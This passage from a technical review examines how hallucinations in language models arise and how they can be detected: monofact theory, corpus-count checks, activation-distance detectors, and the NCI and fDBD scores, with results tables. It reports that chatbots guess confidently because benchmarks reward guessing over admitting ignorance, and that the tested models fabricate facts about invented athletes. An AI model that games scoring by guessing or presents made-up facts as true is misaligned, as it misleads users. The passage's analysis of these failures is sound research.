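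Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small models. They call a fact seen once a "monofact". Their simplest models learned 10,000 statements about films and chose each item in a new statement based only on the item before it. As the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

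They also showed that the same facts can produce different error rates depending on how they are repeated in training. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, the small language model T5-Small hallucinated about 40% less. The repetition deliberately made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produced them more often and guessed less. Late repetition made two versions of GPT-2 hallucinate more, and only early repetition reduced their hallucinations, by 8–10%.

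### Tests that reward guessing

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer only what it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. They argue that chatbots keep guessing after further training partly because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing.

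Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. On such a test, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points when t = 0.9. At that threshold, a model with probability p of being right would score p − 9(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. Guessing a birthday at random would lose almost 9 points on average.

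The argument about scoring is sound, but it describes an ideal test-taker and doesn't show how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from these tests. Kalai and colleagues accept in their summary for general readers that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A better incentive also helps only if the model can detect when it lacks the answer. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues note that a model has to detect that its first attempt at recall has failed before it can decide to reason for longer.

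### Facts seen once and scientific discovery

The original version of the theorem (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model then has almost no chance of saying something both new and true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption to study discovery. It adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If the frontier statements a model produces have a 20% chance of being true, it will average one discovery for every four hallucinations.

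Researchers trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The training sets differed in the share of examples whose combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, appeared only once. The models found more of the test materials as this share rose. The same happened in a second task, editing DNA sequences, and in a version of the materials task that kept the number of different combinations constant.

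When the researchers instead tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the 2024 copy, hallucinations and discoveries both increased, so a detector that flags unseen statements would flag both. The benefit of singletons disappeared when the model trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once. The experiments test a looser idea than the original theorem, because a "monofact" here is a combination of elements seen once, not an individual fact.

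### Searching for the wording

The theory predicts an error rate for a whole model, but a warning system has to assess each answer separately. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether corpus counts can be used for this. They used the RedPajama models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens is public.

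They searched the corpus with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list. A program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, in about 40 steps each, and then calculate the count from their places in the list.

The researchers looked up counts for n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. For a question about the writers of the *Communist Manifesto*, the 3-grams included "on Feb 21". They averaged the counts for all one- to five-token n-grams in the question, and did the same for short n-grams in the answer. They also looked up counts for the whole answer and for the key phrases that GPT-4o picked out of the question. In a second version, they used the counts to calculate how predictable each token was from the few tokens before it.

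The test questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require the model to recall facts, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. On the first two, counts for the question alone separated true from false answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, slightly better than chance. On CoQA, they didn't help. The average log-probability of the answer separated them better on all three sets.

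Unexpectedly, answers that were very common in the corpus were often false, because they tended to be stock phrases, while moderately rare ones were often real names. On CoQA, common answers were much more likely to be correct, but the link weakened when the researchers accepted answers that only partly matched the reference. Part of the link may therefore reflect the length and format of the answers, since a short phrase is more likely than a long one both to occur in the corpus and to match the reference exactly.

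Zhang and colleagues then combined the counts with log-probability. The table shows how often each method correctly classified answers from the 7-billion-parameter model as true or false. Half of the answers were false, so guessing would score 0.5. The decision trees classified each answer using up to three yes-or-no tests on the numbers.

| Question set | Log-probability, one threshold | Log-probability, decision tree | Log-probability and raw counts, decision tree |
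|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.728 |

Only the gain on NQ-Open is large, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. It should be measured against the simple threshold, which scored 0.642, because the tree that used log-probability alone scored lower. The tree with counts was also given the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for the whole gain. The test was also small. Nearly all the NQ-Open accuracies are multiples of 1/165, which suggests five runs with only 33 test questions each. Replacing the raw counts with the predictability scores lowered the tree's accuracy to 0.552.

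Zhang and colleagues found that counts helped to catch outputs containing only "Q:", the marker that introduced each question in the prompt. These outputs are errors, but readers would not mistake them for facts, and one line of code could detect them without a corpus.

Checking for exact wording is also a poor way to tell whether a question is unfamiliar. In NQ-Open questions, 21% of the 4-grams and 44% of the 5-grams never appeared in the corpus. One missing phrase was "asked king to send him", which English speakers can easily understand.

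### Searching for pairs of names

Names vary less than wording. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that, while a model is writing, counts names in the training corpus and fetches Wikipedia documents when the counts look suspicious. They mainly tested it on OLMo-2, an open model with a published corpus of about 4 trillion tokens.

1. Before the model answers, the system finds the names in the question and counts them in the corpus. If the average count is below 1,000, it fetches documents for the model to read.
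2. After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims as triples, such as (Xawery Żuławski, mother, Anna Żuławski).
3. The system counts how often the two names in each triple appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they never do, it searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and has the model rewrite the sentence.

In this example, the model made up the mother's name. The two names never appeared together, and the search led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

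The results also show how informative the first step is by itself. On questions that require combining two or more facts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 without retrieval got 12.8% right when the names in the question were absent from the corpus and 25.9% right when they appeared more than 5,000 times on average. Accuracy was about twice as high for these very common names, but about three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. Ranking the questions by the published frequency bands gives an AUROC of about 0.60, which happens to match what Zhang and colleagues found with a different model, corpus and set of questions.

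Counting pairs of names works better because it tests the answer as well as the question. Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets and had GPT-5.2 mark the hallucinated sentences. Checking for pairs that never appear together caught 52% of the marked sentences in one set and 47% in the other. Most of the errors it missed involved two names that do appear together but have a different relationship from the one claimed. For example, a claim that a film's producer directed it would pass.

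A stricter version also searched for the exact phrase formed by the first name, the relationship and the second name. This raised the detection rates to 81% and 77%. The sample contained only wrong answers, so these figures don't measure how often the check flags true statements. It probably does so often, since so many ordinary 5-grams are missing from a huge corpus. A false alarm does little harm in this system because it only triggers a lookup. It would do more harm if the system withheld the answer or warned the user.

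On one set of questions, the full system raised the share of correct answers from 20.1% to 32.7%, while fetching documents once for every question raised it to 23.7%. This shows that the counts are useful for deciding when to search. It is weaker evidence that they can identify false answers, because part of the improvement came from the fetched documents.

### Why counts mislead in both directions

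A true answer can have a count of zero because it follows from several documents. Suppose one page says that a chemist was born in a certain village, and another says that the village is in Slovenia. A model can correctly name the chemist's country of birth even if no page mentions both. Calderon and colleagues found that when reasoning models thought before answering, they correctly answered questions about up to a fifth of the facts they did not appear to have stored. The models may have worked out these answers in a similar way. Different names for the same thing cause similar false alarms, as when the corpus says "New York City" and the model writes "NYC".

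A false answer can have a high count in the corpus because people often repeat the mistake, or because a wrong name is more common than the right one. Sydney probably appears alongside Australia more often than Canberra does, so counting how often the names appear together would favour Sydney as the capital. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this kind of error mathematically, scoring each name by multiplying how common it is in the corpus by how often it appears with the task in question. When a wrong name scores higher than the right one, the model may choose it even though the prompt favours the right one. The high frequency that causes such an error would also lead a detector to treat the answer as reliable.

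A more basic obstacle is that the training data for most commercial chatbots are secret, but a public corpus can serve as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public text collections and found that they largely agreed on which trivia facts are common or rare, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 corpus to raise GPT-5-chat's score on one question set from 50.1% to 59.7%.

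This agreement may not extend to the rarest facts. TriviaQA mostly asks about facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no matching documents. An obituary that appears once in one collection may be missing from another, so a search of the wrong corpus could flag a birthday the model had learned.

The search tools also have limits. The index for the OLMo-2 corpus takes about 28 terabytes of disk space, though it needs no specialised chips. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the same search engine, Infini-gram, for medical diagnoses, notes that the engine finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. The engine also gives only estimates if either term occurs more than 500,000 times. A fixed index also becomes outdated. Min and colleagues warn that a 2024 corpus cannot verify a claim about a 2025 sports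 result.

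## Can distance from familiar text be measured while the model runs?

Searching the training corpus is slow and requires access to it. A faster detector runs a sample of familiar text through the model once, in advance, and stores a statistical summary of the resulting activations. When a question arrives, the detector computes how far the new activations are from that summary. This adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) reports that one such detector took about 3 milliseconds in use, after 40 seconds of preparation.

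### Distance that allows for the shape of the data

Suppose the detector records only two numbers for each text. Familiar texts average 0 on both, with a variance of 1 on each and a correlation of 0.8, so when one number is high the other usually is too. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 units from the mean, but the second is much more unusual for familiar text because one number is high and the other is low.

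The Mahalanobis distance captures this difference. It divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance of familiar texts in that direction. Along the diagonal where both numbers rise together, the variance is 1.8, so (2, 2) scores 8/1.8, or 4.4. At right angles to that diagonal the variance is only 0.2, so (2, −2) scores 8/0.2, or 40. In any number of dimensions, the formula is

MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

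where μ is the mean of the familiar activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how each number varies and how each pair varies together. (Strictly, this is the squared distance.) The formula comes from the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Under a Gaussian with this mean and covariance, the log of the probability density at x is a constant minus half of MD(x), so the texts with the highest scores are the least probable ones.

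A high score may only mean that a text is odd by any standard. The point (6, 6) also scores 40, because 72/1.8 = 40. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance from a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad sample of general text:

RMD(x) = MD(x) − MD₀(x)

If general text has the same mean and a variance of 4 in every direction, (6, 6) is 18 from the background and (2, −2) is only 2. Their relative scores are 22 and 38. The second point scores higher because it is ordinary for general text but very unusual for familiar text.

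Σ is easy to store. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it takes up about 67 megabytes at four bytes per number, while Local Ensembles would need terabytes.

### Summaries and translations of unfamiliar material

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran the main early test of these distances on models that write text. They used PEGASUS, a model fine-tuned (trained further) to summarize BBC news articles, and a smaller model trained to translate English into French.

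1. They averaged the last-layer activations over all the tokens of an input to get one vector, and did the same for the output.
2. They fitted one Gaussian to the vectors of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the vectors of the articles' reference summaries.
3. For the background, they fitted Gaussians to 10,000 web documents and to the summaries that the model itself wrote of them. The model's own summaries may be poor on such unfamiliar material, which sharpens the contrast with good BBC summaries.
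4. They scored new inputs and outputs by their relative distance.

The translation experiments used the same steps, with 100,000 examples for each Gaussian. The input distance can be computed before the model generates any text, but the output distance requires the generated text.

The AUROC here measures how well a detector distinguishes texts from an unfamiliar source from those from the familiar one, whether or not the model handles the unfamiliar texts badly. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the perplexity of the summary scored 0.424, worse than guessing, because the model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its BBC summaries. The plain output distance scored 0.944 and the relative version 0.958. The relative version scored 0.998 on both Reddit stories and chat transcripts.

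Such a detector can catch one common failure on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model summarized a report about a man who fled the police by jumping into a Kansas City creek as "All images are copyrighted." It gave the same summary for an article about a crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest mark, and both were among the three worst from that source on a score that combined output distance with perplexity. Readers would notice this failure without help, so catching it is a less demanding test than catching a plausible wrong date.

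The translation results are more informative because we can compare them with translation quality. The quality column below gives BLEURT, an automatic score that tracks human judgement fairly well and usually lies between 0 and 1. Translations of held-out sentences of the familiar kind scored 0.674.

| English sentences from | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, relative output distance | Translation quality |
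|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.355 | 0.781 |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.731 |
| News discussions, 2015 | 0.494 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.845 | 0.643 |
| Computing | 0.343 | 0.951 | 0.588 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 | 0.552 |
| The Koran | 0.657 | 0.939 | 0.491 |

The distance was usually smaller for legal texts than for the familiar sentences, so it failed to identify them as a separate source. Ren and colleagues suggest that shared vocabulary contributed, since the legal texts had more words in common with the training data than any other test set. But the model also translated legal texts best of all, so a user would not have wanted a warning. By contrast, the distance was fairly large for the 2014 news stories, yet the model translated them better than the familiar sentences.

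### Does withholding distant outputs raise quality?

Ren and colleagues tested this directly through selective generation, in which a system withholds the outputs with the highest risk scores. Paid raters marked 400 summaries from 1 to 5, 100 from each of four sources. The average marks, as a fraction of the top mark, were 0.70 for the BBC, 0.62 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for chats. The researchers then removed the riskiest summaries step by step and averaged the marks of the rest.

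Filtering by the combined score did raise quality, and it removed Reddit and chat summaries first. Removing only those two sources would raise the average from 2.7 to 3.3 out of 5, but it would also withhold half of all the summaries.

The advantage over perplexity was modest. Averaged over withholding rates, the summaries kept using relative output distance were about 3.5% higher in quality than those kept using perplexity. With the best combination of distance and perplexity, the gain was about 5%. In translation, input distance alone did slightly worse than perplexity, but adding the two rankings together did about 3% better.

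Much of the benefit came from telling sources apart. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0 means no relationship. With all four sources mixed, the relative input distance had a τ of 0.336 with the human marks, but τ was only 0.015 within the BBC articles, −0.033 within CNN and the Daily Mail, and 0.017 within Reddit. The input distance reflected which source an article came from, and the model was worse at some sources, but the distance was almost no help in identifying bad summaries within a source.

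The output distance did better within unfamiliar sources, scoring 0.314 on chats but only 0.053 on BBC articles. Perplexity did the reverse, scoring 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on chats, which explains why the two work well together. Ren and colleagues interpret perplexity as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If the same pattern holds for questions, distance would be of little help to someone asking about familiar subjects.

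### Several clusters and diluted tokens

Darrin and colleagues object that a single Gaussian describes text poorly. Suppose familiar texts form two clusters centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The fitted Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0), where there is hardly any text, and a horizontal variance of 10. An unfamiliar input at (0, 0) scores 0, the most familiar score possible, while the centre of each real cluster scores 0.9. Plots of a translation model's activations showed several clusters. Researchers avoid this problem in text classifiers by fitting one Gaussian per class, but a text generator has no classes.

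Rainproof uses next-token probabilities instead of activations. One version averages the probabilities over the whole output and compares the result with the closest average from a set of familiar examples, so it can handle examples that fall into separate clusters. Another version measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution and needs no examples.

The objection is correct, but the single Gaussian worked better than one would expect from it. When the unfamiliar input was in another language, such as Catalan given to a Spanish translator, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.92, while Rainproof scored 0.95 without examples and 0.88 with them. On new subject matter, such as medical texts, Mahalanobis scored 0.78 and the better version of Rainproof scored 0.86.

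Darrin and colleagues found a more serious problem when they used the detectors as filters, with thresholds set to reject about 20% of familiar sentences. On new subject matter, the Mahalanobis filter rejected 63% of unfamiliar sentences, but the remaining translations were no better on average. Their average BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, was 43.1, compared with 43.3 without a filter. Rainproof with examples rejected about as many sentences and lowered the average to 37.4, so it must have discarded many of the better translations.

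Filtering helped much more when the model could not do the task. The Spanish translator often copied Catalan sentences unchanged instead of translating them into English. For unfamiliar languages, Rainproof without examples raised BLEU from 18.3 to 33.6 by rejecting 83% of the sentences. The Mahalanobis filter rejected 60% and raised BLEU only to 20.6.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness, which comes from averaging token vectors into one. Suppose every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so distances computed from the average can't separate them. Averaging log-probabilities causes a similar problem.

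AP-OOD learns a set of directions from familiar text. For each direction, it gives more weight to the tokens that point that way, takes the weighted average and compares it with the same kind of average over all the familiar text. The score adds up the squared differences:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · zⱼ − wⱼ · μⱼ)²

where wⱼ is a learned direction, zⱼ is the weighted average of the new text's tokens and μⱼ is the weighted average for familiar text. If all tokens have equal weight and there are as many directions as dimensions, this reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

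On the same summarization task, AP-OOD raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.69 to 0.97, using only the inputs. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar articles, it missed 13% of these unfamiliar ones, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 92%. The improvement was smaller for translation, where the average AUROC for outputs rose from 0.71 to 0.77 and AP-OOD missed 70% of unfamiliar sentences. On legal texts, AP-OOD scored 0.57, lower than the Mahalanobis distance's 0.64.

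The gains on summarization are large but only partly answer the objection about clusters. AP-OOD can distinguish several kinds of token within a text, but each direction still has a single reference value, so the method could still fail when whole texts cluster around different values. The tests also measure how well it recognizes unfamiliar sources, which Darrin and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to the quality of the outputs that remain after filtering.

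The results also depend on how researchers fit the Gaussian. The plain output distance scored 0.944 on CNN and Daily Mail articles in Ren and colleagues' study, but only 0.627 when Hofmann and colleagues ran it. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to reference summaries instead of the model's own.

### What a general chatbot can use as its reference

Distance from training data is easier to measure for a news summarizer, which is trained on a narrow domain, than for a chatbot, which is trained on text about nearly everything. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes distance methods as good at spotting unfamiliar inputs but notes that they require the training data, which most developers keep secret. Hofmann and colleagues add that the breadth of this data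 makes it hard to find anything unfamiliar to test on. Training also has several phases, and it is unclear which should define the familiar distribution.

An early test on a general model gave poor results. Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ, a model trained to follow instructions in many languages, to translate sentences into English, using German as the unfamiliar language. The Mahalanobis distance separated German from familiar languages with an AUROC of 0.66, and the best version of Rainproof reached 0.71.

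When the training data is unavailable, a statement's perplexity can be used to estimate how unfamiliar it is to the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses this measure after a check on the open OLMo models found that perplexity closely followed n-gram counts in their training corpus. Perplexity failed in Ren and colleagues' tests, but those tests scored the model's output given an input, so the two results are compatible.

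Another possibility is to change the reference from which distance is measured. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested distances on two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They argue that even complete access to the pretraining data would not be enough, because a model may perform badly on parts of it. When they averaged each answer into one vector, the standard distances ranked answers about as well as chance on most of their eleven datasets.

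They then measured the distance of each token from the tokens of answers already marked correct, or at least good enough. They averaged these distances over the answer at each layer and trained a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from the averages. The table shows the results for Llama as prediction rejection ratios. The ratio is 0 if withholding answers in order of risk works no better than withholding them at random, and 1 if it removes the worst answers first.

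| Questions | Answer probability | Token distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The distance helped a lot with mathematics and exams. On trivia, where a wrong answer is most likely to be a fabrication, it did much worse than the answer's probability, and combining the two barely improved on the probability alone. The combined methods added only 5–8% to the running time, compared with 315–700% for methods that sample several answers.

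These results also depended on having marked answers to similar questions. When the researchers trained the combined method on the other datasets, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below that of probability alone. On MMLU it fell to 0.681, still far above probability alone. Another way of combining the two measures scored higher, at 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU. Both methods measure resemblance to earlier correct answers rather than distance from the training data, which makes them similar to the probes that researchers train on labelled mistakes.

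When a system gives the model documents to read, a detector can also compare the answer with the prompt. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) measures how far the activations of the answer's tokens are from those of the prompt's tokens, and treats a larger distance as a sign of hallucination. This can help detect answers that depart from a supplied document, but a question that only asks for someone's birthday provides little text for the comparison.

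Activations may also repeat information that is easier to get from the model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output signals into one strong detector, then added activations, which raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

### Familiar subjects, false answers

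Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would raise many false alarms. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read both images and text, reports that 65% of its unfamiliar examples did not lead to hallucinations.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for language models. Brzezinka asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters to identify, in one sentence each, famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before each model produced its first token, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its activity was in a few neurons. This measure requires no stored reference text, and it separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. It also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, so it was not just detecting odd strings of letters.

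The models almost never admitted ignorance. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who did not exist, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedge. A warning based on this signal could have helped catch this kind of fabrication by flagging nearly all the invented athletes before the models described them.

But the models also made many errors about famous athletes. Under strict grading, the largest model answered correctly all five times for only 19 of the 42 athletes, and the smallest for none. More lenient grading raised these figures to 33 and 6. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added a false achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. For these athletes, the activity measure was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the model's uncertainty about its first token. An alarm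 based on familiarity would flag a question about an invented footballer but miss the false claim about Lewandowski.

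## Do detectors borrowed from image classification find reasoning errors?

Measuring distance from familiar text requires choosing which text counts as familiar, and it is unclear what to choose for a general chatbot. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by adapting two detectors from image classification that need little besides the model itself.

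An image classifier that has learned only the labels "cat" and "dog" has to give one of them even to a photograph of an aeroplane. OOD detectors for classifiers try to catch such forced answers, which Liu and colleagues liken to hallucinations. They wanted a detector that works on a single answer, because comparing several is awkward for multi-step reasoning, where two correct answers may reach the same result by different routes.

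### Choosing a token as choosing a label

A language model also picks from a fixed list, which is its vocabulary. At each step the last layer produces an activation h, and the output layer holds one weight vector w for every token. The logit of token v is

ℓᵥ = wᵥ · h + bᵥ

where bᵥ is the bias, a fixed amount that the output layer adds for that token whatever the text. The token with the highest logit is the model's first choice, c. Each token therefore owns a region of the space of activations, in which its logit is the highest, and boundaries separate these regions just as they separate "cat" from "dog". Both detectors measure where h lies within the region of c.

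The first detector is NCI, which stands for "neural collapse inspired". It comes from Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in image classifiers after long training. The activations for each class gather tightly around their own mean, and the direction from the overall mean to the class mean lines up with the weight vector of the class. A photograph of a familiar kind should then give an activation that points along the weight vector of its label. A photograph of an unfamiliar kind has no reason to. The score is

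NCI = cos(w_c, h − μ) ‖w_c‖

where μ is the mean activation over the training data and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A low score means high risk.

Suppose a toy output layer has two tokens and no bias, and the mean is at the origin. The chosen token has weights (1, 0), its rival has weights (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). The logits are 3 and 1. The activation is about 18 degrees from the chosen token's weight vector, and NCI is 3/√10, or about 0.949.

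The second detector is fDBD, the "fast decision boundary based detector" from *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023). It measures how far the activation would have to move before a rival token took over. In the toy example, the two logits are equal along the diagonal, where both numbers match. The nearest point on the diagonal to (3, 1) is (2, 2), which is √2 away. For any rival r, the distance is

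D(h, r) = |(w_c − w_r) · h + (b_c − b_r)| / ‖w_c − w_r‖

The numerator is the chosen token's lead in logits, and the denominator is the distance between the two weight vectors. The formula ignores all other tokens. The real distance to the region where r wins outright can therefore be longer, but the formula is exact for the nearest boundary. The score divides by the activation's distance from the mean and averages over the k rivals with the highest logits:

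fDBD = (1/k) Σᵣ D(h, r) / ‖h − μ‖

In the example this gives √2/√10, or about 0.447. An activation of (30, 10) is ten times as far from both the boundary and the mean, so it also gets 0.447. But the softmax gives the chosen token 88% at (3, 1) and practically 100% at (30, 10).

The two scores also respond differently when the tokens are almost tied. If the activation moves to (3, 2.9), NCI falls only to 0.72, while fDBD falls to 0.02.

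Liu and colleagues average either score over all the tokens in an answer and flag answers with a low average. They always compute the score for the model's most likely token, even when random sampling has picked another. They expected this mismatch to be brief, because an unlikely token tends to make the model uncertain about the next few tokens, and the scores reflect that uncertainty. On commonsense questions, fDBD's performance hardly changed as they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0.

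### Results on reasoning questions

Liu and colleagues used three sets of questions. CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has five-option questions, such as where a revolving door might also serve as a security measure. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and AQuA has multiple-choice mathematics problems. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers counted every wrong final answer as a hallucination.

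They compared their scores with ten baselines, all of which work without training a separate detector. Besides perplexity, the ones that did best on at least one set were:

- the maximum softmax probability, which uses the probability of the model's first-choice token
- the probability of the answer, adjusted for length
- P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true
- SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers

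The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is no better than guessing. The fDBD column uses the value of k that worked best on a separate set of questions.

| Model and questions | Perplexity | Best baseline | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 63.2 | 66.0 (maximum softmax) | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.3 (SelfCheckGPT) | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 72.9 | 72.9 (perplexity) | 74.4 | 76.2 |
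| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 61.9 | 68.0 (P(True)) | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.5 | 76.2 (SelfCheckGPT) | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 71.7 | 74.2 (adjusted probability) | 78.2 | 78.2 |

fDBD beat perplexity by 3 to 11 points, but it beat the best baseline in each row by only 1 to 5. Some of these gaps are too small to trust. AQuA has only 254 questions, and if half the answers were wrong, a score of 76 would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. (The error in the gap between two scores is smaller, because both scores rank the same answers.)

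fDBD's consistency is a better argument for it than the size of its lead in any one comparison. P(True) was the best baseline for Qwen on CSQA, but for Llama it scored 47.7 on the same questions and 39.4 on AQuA, worse than guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 59 and 70 throughout. The methods that compare answers may have scored lower because the researchers drew only three samples per question, although SelfCheckGPT barely improved on AQuA with ten.

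The scores also take little compute. Llama took 31.9 milliseconds per token without a detector and 32.7 with fDBD, an increase of about 2%. Choosing k requires some questions with known answers, but using every competing token in the vocabulary instead lowered performance by about one point at most.

The advantage carried over to other models. On Qwen-3-32B, the largest one tested, fDBD scored 65.7 on CSQA, 80.6 on GSM8K and 65.4 on AQuA, while perplexity scored 58.4, 76.9 and 53.9. NCI did less well on this model and fell just below perplexity on GSM8K, at 75.8. On CSQA, fDBD improved with model size across the smaller Qwen3 models, from 58.9 with 0.6 billion parameters to 66.9 with 8 billion. It also beat the single-answer baselines on Mistral-7B.

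NCI can fail on very small models. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a squared version of NCI on Llama-3.2-1B. The squared version scored 74.9 on GSM8K but 50.3 on AQuA, which is no better than guessing.

These are useful improvements on a weak baseline, but the detectors still miss many errors. At an AUROC of 69, a detector comparing a wrong answer with a right one rates the wrong one as safer nearly a third of the time.

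### Short answers and fabrication

None of these three tests isolates fabrications. In a typical GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The prompt contains every number the model needs, so a wrong answer usually comes from a reasoning error rather than a missing fact.

TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, comes closer to testing factual knowledge. Another language model judged which answers were true. On Llama-3.2-3B, NCI scored 68.2 and fDBD 67.8, compared with 63.8 for perplexity. So even on these questions, both detectors tended to give false answers somewhat lower scores than true ones.

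Liu and colleagues acknowledge, without giving figures, that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. This limitation is important for catching fabrications because a made-up birthday or surname is also a short answer.

A possible reason is that fDBD can detect differences among near-certain tokens that perplexity almost erases. Suppose two tokens compete, and the logit of the model's first choice leads by 5 in one answer and by 10 in another. Its probability is 99.3% in the first case and 99.995% in the second, so the log-probabilities differ by less than 0.01, but the distance to the boundary doubles if nothing else changes. A long chain of reasoning contains many such tokens. An answer of three tokens, one of which states the fact, contains little of this extra information.

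*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also suggests that a detector's performance on mathematics is a poor guide to its performance on facts. Detectors that use uncertainty or activations were among the stronger ones on GSM8K, but the paper describes uncertainty as a weak signal for errors that come from wrong knowledge.

### What happened to the training data

The original scores contain one quantity that describes the training data, the mean activation μ. Since the training text of most language models is out of reach, Liu and colleagues replace this mean with the point at which the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible:

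h* = −(WᵀPW)⁺ WᵀP b

where the rows of W are the weight vectors, b lists the biases, P subtracts the average over the vocabulary, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of an inverse for matrices that have none. They argue that in a well-trained classifier the mean lies near this point of greatest uncertainty. If the chosen token in the toy example had a bias of 2, the point would be (−1, 1), where both logits equal 1.

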